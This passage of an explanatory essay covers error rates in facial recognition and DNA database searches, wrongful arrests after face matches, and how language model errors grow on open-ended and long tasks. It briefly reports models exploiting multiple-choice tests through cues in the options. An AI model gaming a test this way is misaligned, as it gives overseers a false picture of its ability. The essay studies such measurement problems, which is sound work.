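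The average also doesn't show who the errors affect. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people falsely alerted in 2024–25 were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Its significance depends on who walked past the cameras. If black people made up 30% of the faces and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 630 such years. If they made up half, it would happen about once in 18. So chance is a poor explanation unless the Met's crowds were very different from London as a whole. The imbalance could come from the make-up of the watchlist as well as from the matcher, since people tend to be mistaken for others who resemble them.

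### What the police don't count

The Met's log has columns for true alerts, false alerts and arrests, but none for listed people the software missed, because nobody at the roadside knows about them. The precision is 99.5% whether the software detected 90% of the listed people who passed in 2024–25 and missed about 230, or detected half and missed about 2,070.

A stricter threshold can reduce the false alerts in the log and raise the precision while the software misses more wanted people. To measure how many it misses, testers have to put volunteers on the watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how many the software finds.

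A correct alert also doesn't always give officers a reason to arrest someone. The Met made 962 arrests from its 2,077 alerts, or 46%. Many people on its watchlist are there because a court has imposed conditions on them, and officers may check that they are complying and let them go. In Western Australia, 146 of the people identified were registered sex offenders, and the trial led to 122 arrests. The 99.5% figure measures only whether the software had the right person.

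### A DNA match from a database

Long before police used live facial recognition, statisticians were arguing about DNA searches. Larger searches produce more false matches, so the argument began with whether a court should trust a match less when police found the suspect by searching a large database than when they tested one man.

Diana Sylvester, a nurse in San Francisco, was sexually assaulted and killed in 1972. Three decades later, a laboratory recovered a partial DNA profile from the evidence, and investigators compared it with about 338,000 profiles in California's offender database. It matched one man, John Puckett. About one unrelated person in 1.1 million would match such a profile by coincidence. Prosecutors had little other evidence against Puckett beyond his presence in the area at the time and a later record of sexual assaults. The jury heard the figure of one in 1.1 million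 and convicted him in 2008.

The defence wanted the jury to hear a different figure, nearly one in three, but the judge excluded it. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council had recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles searched, which for Puckett means dividing 338,000 by 1.1 million. The committee reasoned that a search gives a coincidental match many chances to occur, so a match found this way should carry less weight in court.

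The one-in-three figure is the average number of coincidental matches in a search of that size. By the growth formula, the chance of at least one is 26%. That 26% is an FPIR, the chance that the search names somebody when the killer isn't in the database. Like the one-in-1.1-million figure, it is easy to misread as the chance that Puckett was innocent.

The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued that the recommendation was wrong, and that a match from a search is slightly stronger evidence than a match from a single test, because a search that finds one match also rules out everyone else in the database. If the database held everyone alive and exactly one person matched, that person would have to be the source. Yet the recommended multiplication by the size of the database would make the evidence against him almost worthless.

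Their argument can be put in figures. Suppose M men could equally well have left the sample, and an innocent man matches with probability p. Police test one of them, and he matches. Before the test his chance of being the source was 1/M. He was certain to match if he was the source, and had a chance p if he wasn't. Bayes' rule gives the chance that he is the source as

1 / (1 + (M − 1)p)

The term (M − 1)p is the number of other men who would match by coincidence, on average.

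Now suppose that police search a database of n of these men instead, and exactly one matches. The source can't be any of the other n − 1, because he would have matched. The only remaining rivals are the M − n men outside the database, so the chance becomes

1 / (1 + (M − n)p)

Since M − n is never larger than M − 1, the search never lowers the figure. This table uses Puckett's numbers.

| Men who could have left the sample (M) | One man tested, and he matches | One match in 338,000 records |
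|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 69% | 87% |
| 2 million | 35% | 40% |
| 10 million | 9.9% | 10.2% |

The San Francisco Bay Area had about 4.6 million inhabitants in 1970, so two million is a generous estimate of the number of men old enough. If all of them were possible suspects, Puckett would be more likely innocent than guilty on the DNA evidence alone, whether police had searched a database or had picked his name from a telephone book and tested him.

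Counting cases shows how the two sides' numbers fit together. Suppose there are 1,000 murders like this one, each with two million possible culprits, of whom 338,000 are in the database. The killer will be in the database in about 169 cases, and about 124 of those searches will return him and nobody else. In the other 831 cases, about 188 searches will return a single innocent man. Of the 312 searches with exactly one match, 40% identify the killer, as in the table.

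The count of 188 is so large because it includes the National Research Council's multiplication. But doubling the size of the database also doubles the chance that it contains the killer. This cancels the extra chances of coincidence, leaving the small benefit from ruling people out. Police can use the council's figure to estimate how many false names their searches will produce, but a jury considering one name needs the precision.

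Ruling people out probably helped less in Puckett's case than the table suggests. Many people in the database of the 2000s were children or not yet born in 1972, and some were women, so their failure to match did not narrow the set of possible sources. If only a tenth of the records belonged to men who could have been the source, the figure for two million possible sources is 36%, barely above the figure for a single test. The assumption that all M men are equally likely is also too simple, because a man with a record of sexual assaults is a more likely source than one without. Puckett had such a record, which raises his figure by an amount that nobody can calculate exactly.

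Balding and Donnelly make the stronger argument about the search itself. The National Research Council was right to worry about such cases, but the danger comes from the lack of other evidence. If police already have a suspect, and witnesses and records make it as likely as not that he did it, a DNA match at one in 1.1 million raises the odds from even to 1.1 million to one. If the match is the only evidence against a man, the same result leaves the odds that he did it at about two to three.

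Other evidence can close that gap after the search. If investigators find evidence that is a hundred times more likely to turn up when Puckett is the source than when he isn't, the odds that he was the source rise from 2:3 to about 66:1. The evidence counts equally whether they find it before or after the match, as long as the match hasn't influenced how they read it.

The argument also applies to faces, but its assumption that the true source always matches has to be dropped, because a face matcher sometimes misses him. The people in the gallery who didn't match are less likely to be the man in the picture, but the search hasn't ruled them out.

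### Impostors at the gate

A one-to-one check also has a base rate, which is the share of impostors among the people who present themselves. That share is presumably very low at a passport gate. The passport in the traveller's name also provides additional evidence of identity that a database match alone lacks.

Suppose a million travellers use the gate and ten of them carry somebody else's passport. Suppose also that the gate has the error rates of the mid-ranked algorithm in NIST's tests, which rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. The gate would almost certainly stop all ten impostors, but it would also stop about 10,800 honest travellers. An officer who treated every rejection as attempted fraud would be right in fewer than one in 1,000 cases.

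The gate is almost always right when it opens, partly because so few travellers are impostors. Even a gate that opened for everybody would be right for 999,990 travellers in a million. The matcher also accepts real impostors more often than the FMR, because that rate comes from random pairs of people, and somebody who borrows a passport will look for one with a face like his own.

A match in a one-to-one check means as little as the railway police's single alert if enough impostors try it. A thief who tries his face once on each of a million stolen iPhones can expect to unlock about one, if Apple's figure is right, and any match he gets is false.

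## Does a human check undo the errors that a search creates?

When police search a large gallery of faces, the software proposes candidates, and a reviewer usually compares them with the picture from the crime scene before police arrest anyone. The hope is that this review works like the passport gate, with one person deciding whether two faces match.

People are worse at that comparison than most of us expect. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with the people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. Reviewing a candidate list is itself a small one-to-many search, so the chance of a false match grows with the length of the list. By the growth formula, a reviewer with the officers’ error rate who judges eight strangers separately has about a 70% chance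 (1 − 0.86^8) of accepting at least one of them. Even a reviewer who accepts only 1% of strangers has an 87% chance of accepting at least one from a list of 200.

Real reviewers choose at most one candidate and compare the candidates with each other, so these figures are rough. They also leave out the main difficulty, which is that the strangers on the list are the ones who look most like the man in the still. A reviewer's error rate with ordinary strangers doesn't apply to these lookalikes, who resemble him more closely when the gallery is larger.

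The same things that fool the software also tend to fool the reviewer. According to *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, false matches from current algorithms probably pair people who share obvious features, so a reviewer may find them very hard to reject. Misses are easier to catch because the reviewer can often see the cause, such as a mask or an injury.

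### Lineups with the closest stranger

Police often put the chosen candidate's photograph in a lineup with five *fillers*, pictures of people they know to be innocent, and ask a witness whether the culprit is there. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tests lineups in which the candidate is an innocent lookalike from a search.

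The researchers recruited 104 people at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana and gave each of them six lineups. Before each lineup, the participant studied a photograph of a man and then sorted eight more pictures by whether they showed him. Participants had to sort the pictures correctly before they could go on. After a one-minute break, the participant looked at six new pictures, one at a time, and said whether each showed the man.

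Some lineups contained another photograph of the man. The rest instead contained the stranger whom face recognition software had ranked closest to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. Each man's five fillers were the same in every version. In the lineups without him, the correct response was to pick nobody.

| "Suspect" in the lineup | Trials | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence in a pick (1–10) |
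|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Closest stranger among 500 | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Closest stranger among 5,000 | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Closest stranger among 24,000 | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

Participants picked the stranger from the largest gallery more than twice as often as they picked the strangers from the smaller ones. When that stranger was in the lineup, they picked somebody 62.5% of the time, which was not significantly less often than when the man himself was there.

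In a fair lineup without the culprit, the innocent suspect should receive about one pick in six, like each of the fillers. The strangers from the two smaller galleries received one pick in five, and the stranger from the largest received nearly one in three. Picking a filler harms nobody, because police already know the filler is innocent. But the fillers protect an innocent suspect only if they look about as much like the culprit as he does.

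A witness's pick is also weaker evidence when the suspect came from a larger gallery. Participants picked the right man in 54.9% of cases and the stranger from the gallery of 500 in 8.2%, so a pick multiplies the odds that the suspect is the culprit by about 6.7. With the gallery of 24,000, it multiplies them by only 2.7. If the odds were even before the lineup, a pick raises the suspect's chance of being the culprit to 87% with the smaller gallery and 73% with the larger one. A detective who doesn't allow for the size of the search will trust the witness too much.

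Argueta and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that larger galleries make people more confident in their wrong picks. Confidence was significantly higher with the gallery of 24,000 than with the gallery of 5,000, but not significantly higher than with the gallery of 500. The averages also include people who picked fillers. People who picked nobody were about equally confident in all four kinds of lineup.

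The participants were students who had studied a face closely a minute earlier, whereas a real witness may have seen a stranger briefly, weeks before. All the faces were of Black men and came from one collection of American booking photographs. Only six of these men appeared in the lineups from the largest gallery, so one or two unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the increase.

The software's average similarity score for the closest stranger rose from 0.18 to 0.25 when the gallery grew tenfold, then to 0.41 when it grew about fivefold more. The score should not have risen more when the gallery grew by a smaller factor. Chance may have contributed, or the use of a later version of the collection for the largest gallery. The experiment is good evidence that closer lookalikes lead to more wrong picks, but it can't show how fast the risk grows in a database of millions.

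### Professionals with candidate lists

Specialists make fewer errors than untrained people, but they still make many. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used an older version of the Cognitec software that British police now use. The software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned photographs of the eight people who looked most like each applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. The other half contained only strangers.

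Seven specialist examiners gave the right answer for 69.1% of the lists, compared with 48.1% for 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their daily work and 47.6% for 48 untrained people. Answering "not here" every time would have scored 50% without catching any fraud. Years of service made no difference to accuracy. The specialists did better because they picked fewer wrong people, but they overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else.

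In an earlier experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people made errors on 30% of ten-face arrays drawn from a much smaller set of pictures. The passport photographs were taken years apart, which makes it harder to recognize an applicant who is on the list but can't explain the errors on lists without the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software, which had found closer lookalikes in its huge database than human researchers had found in their small ones.

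Reviewers make more errors when the search returns a longer list. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 pictures led to more false alarms and fewer correct picks than shorter lists, among experienced reviewers as well as beginners. Correct answers usually came quickly. Reviewers who didn't find a match quickly tended to guess, often wrongly.

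A better algorithm can also make the reviewer's job harder. In an experiment that Argueta and colleagues summarize, Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared candidate lists from older and newer matchers. The newer lists contained more convincing wrong candidates, and reviewers working with them were less likely to find the right person when he was there or to reject everyone when he wasn't.

Police can still identify more culprits with newer software, even if reviewers do worse with its lists. Suppose an old matcher lists the culprit in 80% of searches and the reviewer picks him out of 70% of those lists. Together they identify him in 56% of searches. If a new matcher lists him in 98% of searches but the reviewer picks him out of only 60% of those lists, they identify him in 59%. This gain is possible only when the culprit is in the gallery. When he isn't, a better matcher without a threshold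 only gives the reviewer a more convincing wrong candidate.

### Seeing the score first

Reviewers often see more than the two faces. The screen may also show the software's similarity score or the candidate's criminal record. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people online to compare a robber's picture with three candidates, all of them presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the candidates.

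Participants rated the resemblance on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 4.2 to whichever face had the score of 98, 3.6 to the one with 90 and 3.2 to the one with 84. Nearly three-quarters picked one of the three as the robber. In a second task, they most often picked whichever man the researchers had, again at random, described as a repeat offender. The participants were members of the public, and most did badly on a test of whether they had paid attention. But Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment on professional fingerprint examiners, who were more likely to declare a match with whichever print came first on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order.

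A criminal record can be relevant evidence, as it was in the Puckett case. But if knowing about the record makes the reviewer see a closer resemblance, the police end up counting it twice, once directly and once through the reviewer's opinion.

People who see an algorithm's answer can do worse than the algorithm alone. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found this in one-to-one comparisons, where participants often failed to correct the algorithm's mistakes. Results are better when the person and the algorithm judge separately. In a test reported in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), combining one examiner's answers with those of the leading algorithm gave perfect accuracy.

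### How two innocent people were picked out

In October 2018, a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police later took a still from the shop's security video and searched a database of about 49 million photographs, roughly 2,000 times the size of the largest Notre Dame gallery. The software returned 243 candidates. An examiner chose the ninth, an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams.

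Detroit police then put that photograph in a lineup. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, they showed the lineup to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the video. She picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his family, and he spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case.

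The software, the examiner and the contractor all pointed to Williams after comparing the same video with the same old photograph, so the three steps were separate only on paper. The police should have stopped before the lineup, when only resemblance connected him with the shop. A detective could have asked where he was on the evening of the theft and learned that he was driving home from work and had posted a video from his car.

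Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent far longer in jail. In April and May 2025, somebody used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran photographs from the suspects' fake cards through their own face search software, which returned Lipps.

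West Fargo shared the result with detectives in Fargo. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the Fargo detectives wrongly assumed their colleagues had also searched the banks' surveillance pictures. A search with a card's photograph can at best find the person on the card. A thief may carry a card with someone else's face on it, so even a perfect match would not have shown who took the money.

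US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025, while she was looking after four children. NewsTalk 98.7 reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before she was moved to North Dakota, where she was held until Christmas Eve. She got out after her lawyer obtained bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

Police could have asked for those records before they sought a warrant, and could have asked West Fargo which pictures it had used in its search. Fargo's police chief sent the surveillance pictures to the state's face search system only in March 2026, three months after her release. West Fargo's detectives had the same match but charged nobody in their own case because they didn't have enough evidence.

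Fingerprint examiners have made the same kind of error. After the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, the FBI searched its fingerprint database with a partial print from a bag of detonators. The search returned 20 candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all examined the same pair of prints and declared a match. Mayfield spent two weeks in detention before the Spanish police, who had doubted the match from the start, identified the print as another man's. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the two men's prints were unusually similar, and that searching such a large database had made the FBI more likely to find a print that similar.

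### What a second check has to add

Bayes' rule shows how much a second check is worth after a search:

odds after the check = odds after the search × (how often the check passes the right person) / (how often it passes a wrong person whom the search put first)

People tend to get the last rate wrong. For a face comparison, it rises as the gallery grows, because the closest stranger looks more like the thief. For a bank record, it stays the same, because looking like a thief in Fargo doesn't make a woman any more likely to have been in Fargo. In general, a second check helps to the extent that it uses information the search did not. The same is true when a checker reviews the best of many answers from an AI.

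A second look at the same two pictures can still help. A reviewer may notice a scar that the software didn't account for, and the 2018 test suggests that people and algorithms make partly different mistakes. But the review helps less when the reviewer has seen the software's score. Reviewers are also limited to what the pictures show, so even ten of them couldn't tell apart two men who look the same in a blurred still.

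Police can sometimes get more evidence about a match from the gallery, because many people have several photographs on file. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) examines where a candidate's other photographs rank. A stranger may rank first because one photograph happens to match the search image in expression, beard or lighting, but his other photographs are unlikely to share that likeness. In one test with good pictures, when the candidate's second photograph ranked just behind the first, the person searched for was in the gallery about 85% of the time.

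That figure comes from a test in which half of the searches were for people in the gallery. If only one search in ten were for someone in the gallery, the same result would mean a chance of about 39%. The check also does little to protect an identical twin, because all of his photographs will look like his brother.

Independent evidence can only help if the police give it proper weight. Officers in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a restaurant. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, a face match was the main evidence police used against his alibi. This was backwards, because an alibi should be able to overturn a match from a large search. Dillon was later cleared and is now suing.

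### Rules that demand other evidence

Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, which Argueta and colleagues quote, police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless they have "other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. Psychologists' guidelines from 2020 give similar advice for lineups in general, recommending that police have evidence against a person before they show his picture to a witness.

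Such a law would have blocked the lineup that led to Williams's arrest, at least until the detectives had found evidence other than the facial match. Its value will depend on what courts accept as other evidence. A detective's opinion that the two pictures look alike should not count, since it only repeats the comparison the search already made. The law also would not protect a suspect whom police arrest without a lineup.

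A federal case in Kentucky deals with that situation. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, accusing him of relying solely on face recognition. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

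Meredith also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued unless they violated clearly established law. He saw "good reason" to believe that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. This early ruling by one trial court doesn't bind other courts. Nobody has yet proved what Kilmer did, and he denies wrongdoing.

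According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy of treating a face match only as a lead. Many forces have such a policy, but it doesn't help a suspect if a detective ignores it and the judge who signs the warrant never learns where the name came from. A duty to tell the judge would let someone outside the investigation ask what else links the suspect to the crime. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

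In September 2026, Lipps sued Fargo and one of its detectives for $10 million (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). The city's interim police chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that the original investigation "could have been more complete", and the department has adopted a formal policy on face recognition. By early December, the city had asked the court to throw out her case (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*).

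## Do AI models err more when the task is open-ended?

A user can ask a language model whether Ada Lovelace was born on 10 December, or ask it when she was born. With the yes-or-no question, the user supplies a candidate answer and the model accepts or rejects it, much as the border gate accepts or rejects a traveller's claim. With the open question, the model has to pick one date out of 366 or admit that it doesn't know. The terms from biometrics correspond roughly like this:

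| Biometrics | AI task |
|---|---|
| Claimed identity | A candidate answer that the user supplies |
| Record on file | A reference answer that somebody has already established |
| Gallery | All the answers the model could give |
| Threshold | The confidence below which the model declines to answer |
| Person not in the gallery | A question with no right answer, or one whose answer the model never learned |

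A chatbot that always answers, like a face search that always returns names, gives a wrong answer when it has no right one. If it declines whenever its confidence is low, it makes fewer errors but leaves more questions unanswered, just as the face search does when the detective raises its match threshold. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The growth formula requires a number of comparisons, which the police can get by counting the records in their gallery. A language model asked why customers are leaving a company doesn't compare the question with each possible answer in turn. The possible answers can't be counted either, since "high prices" and "cheaper competitors" may be one answer or two. Having more possible wrong answers also doesn't necessarily make errors more likely. There are infinitely many wrong answers to 17 × 24, but a calculator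 returns 408 every time.

A chatbot searching the web can mistake a similar source for the right one, much as a face search can match a stranger who looks like the culprit. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 questions about the day's BBC stories. In about a third of the 1,497 errors classified, the chatbot had found a source on the right topic but with different details. For example, a BBC story in Hindi gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a chatbot answered from English-language sources that gave 10–12%.

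The growth formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots from all four companies they tested gave similar wrong answers to the Hindi questions, and they suspect that the companies' search systems share a weakness. Getting the same answer from three chatbots is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

The border gate can compare a traveller with a photograph of the right person, but many AI tasks have no right answer on file, so a judge has to assess the answer on its merits. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps. One model answered hard mathematics problems, and other models marked its work. A marker scored 1 if it agreed perfectly with the true marks and 0 if it agreed no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion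 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 0.72 when it saw only the question and the answer, and 0.98 when it also saw the reference answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 1/400 the size, scored 0.97 with the reference answer, higher than DeepSeek-V3 scored without it.

Some tasks can be graded without a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues point out that a judge can check directly whether a network contains a loop. Thousands of networks may be correct, so comparing a new one with a single correct example would be harder.

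### Judging an answer and producing one

In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a huge body of text. This produces a *base model*, which developers then adjust in post-training to make it more helpful and accurate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that, roughly, a base model produces errors at least twice as often as it misjudges whether an answer is valid.

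Their judging test is artificial. Half of the test consists of valid answers, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and the other half consists of wrong answers chosen at random. Nobody asks the model for its opinion. An answer counts as accepted if the model would produce it with a probability above a fixed threshold. The theorem then states:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − k/K − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are errors, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the judging test that the model gets wrong. K is the smallest number of possible errors for any question, k is the largest number of valid answers for any question, and the threshold is 1/K. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

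The proof treats answers above and below the threshold separately. When asked the question, the model produces each wrong answer above the threshold with probability greater than 1/K. Each one makes up at most 1/(2K) of the judging test for that question, because errors fill half the test and there are at least K of them. Every wrong answer that the model accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

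Below the threshold, the model's misjudgements are valid answers that it rejects. Suppose these make up a share m of the training text, and so m/2 of the judging test. Then at least m − δ of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold. Valid answers can make up at most k/K of that output, since each question has at most k of them and each has a probability of at most 1/K. The rest, at least m − δ − k/K, consists of errors. Adding the results for the two sides gives the theorem.

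Suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people come up equally often, and ignore leap years. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays. For the other 200 people, it gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each question has one valid answer and 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. A guessed date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects every date for those 200 people. It therefore rejects a fifth of the valid answers and accepts no wrong ones, so err_iiv is 10%. The miscalibration δ is zero, because 80% of the model's output and 80% of the training text lie above the threshold. By the theorem, the model must err at least 2 × 10% − 1/364 = 19.7% of the time. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right.

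The factor of two is less important than it sounds, because doubling the judging error mostly puts it on the same scale as the rate of wrong answers. A model that has learned nothing misjudges half of the test but gets almost every birthday wrong.

The theorem's bound depends on the number of possible answers, but the effect soon levels off. For a true-or-false question, k/K is 1 and the bound disappears. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for questions with C options and one right answer, where the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest judging error that any model of the same type could reach. The multiplier is 1 for two options, 1.5 for four and almost 2 for a thousand, and it stays below 2 however many options there are. In a face search, by contrast, the average number of false matches keeps growing with the size of the gallery.

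Whether the model could have learned the answer matters more than how open-ended the task is. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

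### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes training text without errors, and the many errors in real text probably raise the error rate further. The theorem is most informative when δ is small. That is a reasonable assumption for a base model, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its score on the usual training objective. Post-training can make δ larger. Calibration charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterward. The theorem therefore sets no firm minimum for the error rate of a finished chatbot.

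It also works in only one direction, since a model that judges well may still produce many errors. The judging test uses random wrong answers, which are easier to reject than the model's own mistakes. Similarly, a random stranger is easier to reject than the closest lookalike in a database of millions.

If the model in the example says "I don't know" for the 200 people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, it makes no errors. The theorem still holds because δ rises to 20%, the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold (100%) and the share of the training text above it (80%). With "I don't know" as a second valid answer, the bound is 20% − 2/364 − 20%, which is below zero, so the theorem no longer implies any errors.

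Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never errs because it uses only a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This is an extreme case of narrow scoping, and it depends on refusing questions as much as on answering them.

Developers have had little reason to train models to decline to answer. Most of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. The target would work much like the police's threshold, and users could set it according to the harm an error would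 do.

Other mathematical models of generation allow a more hopeful result. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, an algorithm sees valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. If the possible languages form a countable collection, the algorithm can stop making errors after a finite time. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, show that for some larger collections the errors never stop, although their share can shrink to zero. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can limit itself to safe strings, whereas a calibrated base model must reproduce the full range of its training text, including facts it has seen too rarely to learn.

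### The same questions with and without options

Asking the same questions in closed and open form gives a more direct comparison. Suzgun and colleagues did this with one day's news questions in April 2026. Across 850 pairs of answers, the chatbots were right 86.9% of the time when they chose from five options and 70–71% when they wrote their own answer. The drop in accuracy ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for the older and smaller GPT-4o mini.

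Lucky guesses explain only a little of this gap. If a chatbot can answer a share s of the questions and picks at random from five options on the rest, it scores s + (1 − s)/5. A score of 86.9% implies s is 83.6%, which is still about 13 points above the free-answer result.

Most of the gap must come from the help the options give. A chatbot with a rough idea of the answer can recognize the nearest option or rule out unlikely ones. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, the chatbots had no access to the stories, which were newer than their training data. They still answered 51–61% of the questions about North American news correctly, compared with 20% for random choice. Part of that score reflects background knowledge, but the options let the chatbots pick the right answer even when their knowledge was incomplete.

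The gap can be larger when the model has to calculate. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 670 problems about the atmosphere. In one version, the model chose from four options. In the other, it wrote a program that had to compute the answer to within a set tolerance. The results here use the most generous one, 20%.

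| Model | Choosing from options | Corrected for guessing | Computing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% |

This happened partly because models sometimes computed a badly wrong value, noticed that it wasn't among the options, and picked the closest one, as their written answers show. Some of the gap also came from faulty answer keys for 19 of the 67 problem templates. Without those templates, the gap falls to between 12 and 27 points across all six models that Ran and colleagues compared.

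Even so, the best models can make few errors when they are given no options and the answer could be any number. Ran and colleagues also built their own set of 436 problems and checked the answers more carefully. GPT-5.5, this time with step-by-step reasoning switched on, answered 97.6% of them correctly. The problems and settings differ from those in the table, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

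Models can beat chance on some multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It was right 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where random choice among ten options gives 10%. Wrong options often differ from right ones in style or detail, especially when an AI wrote the wrong ones. Models can also exploit these differences without special training. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), one model beat random guessing by 13 points after seeing only the options.

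These cues don't help a company find out why its customers are leaving unless someone has already written a shortlist that includes the true reason. A multiple-choice test, like a closed-set face search, provides little evidence about what happens when the right answer isn't among the options.

Suzgun and colleagues built a false detail into their questions, such as the wrong source for a statistic, and added "insufficient information" to the answer options. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false detail 64% of the time. Limiting the chatbots to a short list of answers therefore didn't prevent errors when the question itself was flawed.

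### How errors add up over a long task

Open-ended tasks are often long, which gives errors a second way to grow. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step fails with probability e independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance of success is

(1 − e)^T

The same growth formula applies to steps as to records. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance of getting through all 100 steps is 37%. Raising the reliability of each step by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, increases that chance to 90%.

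In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to AI agents, systems that work through a task by themselves. He used data from METR, an organization that tests AI models and measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If so, its success rate would halve each time the task lengthened by the agent's 50% horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long.

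Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take people that long. If the chance of failure were the same for each minute of work a task takes a person, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take people just under four hours and 99% of tasks that take them ten minutes.

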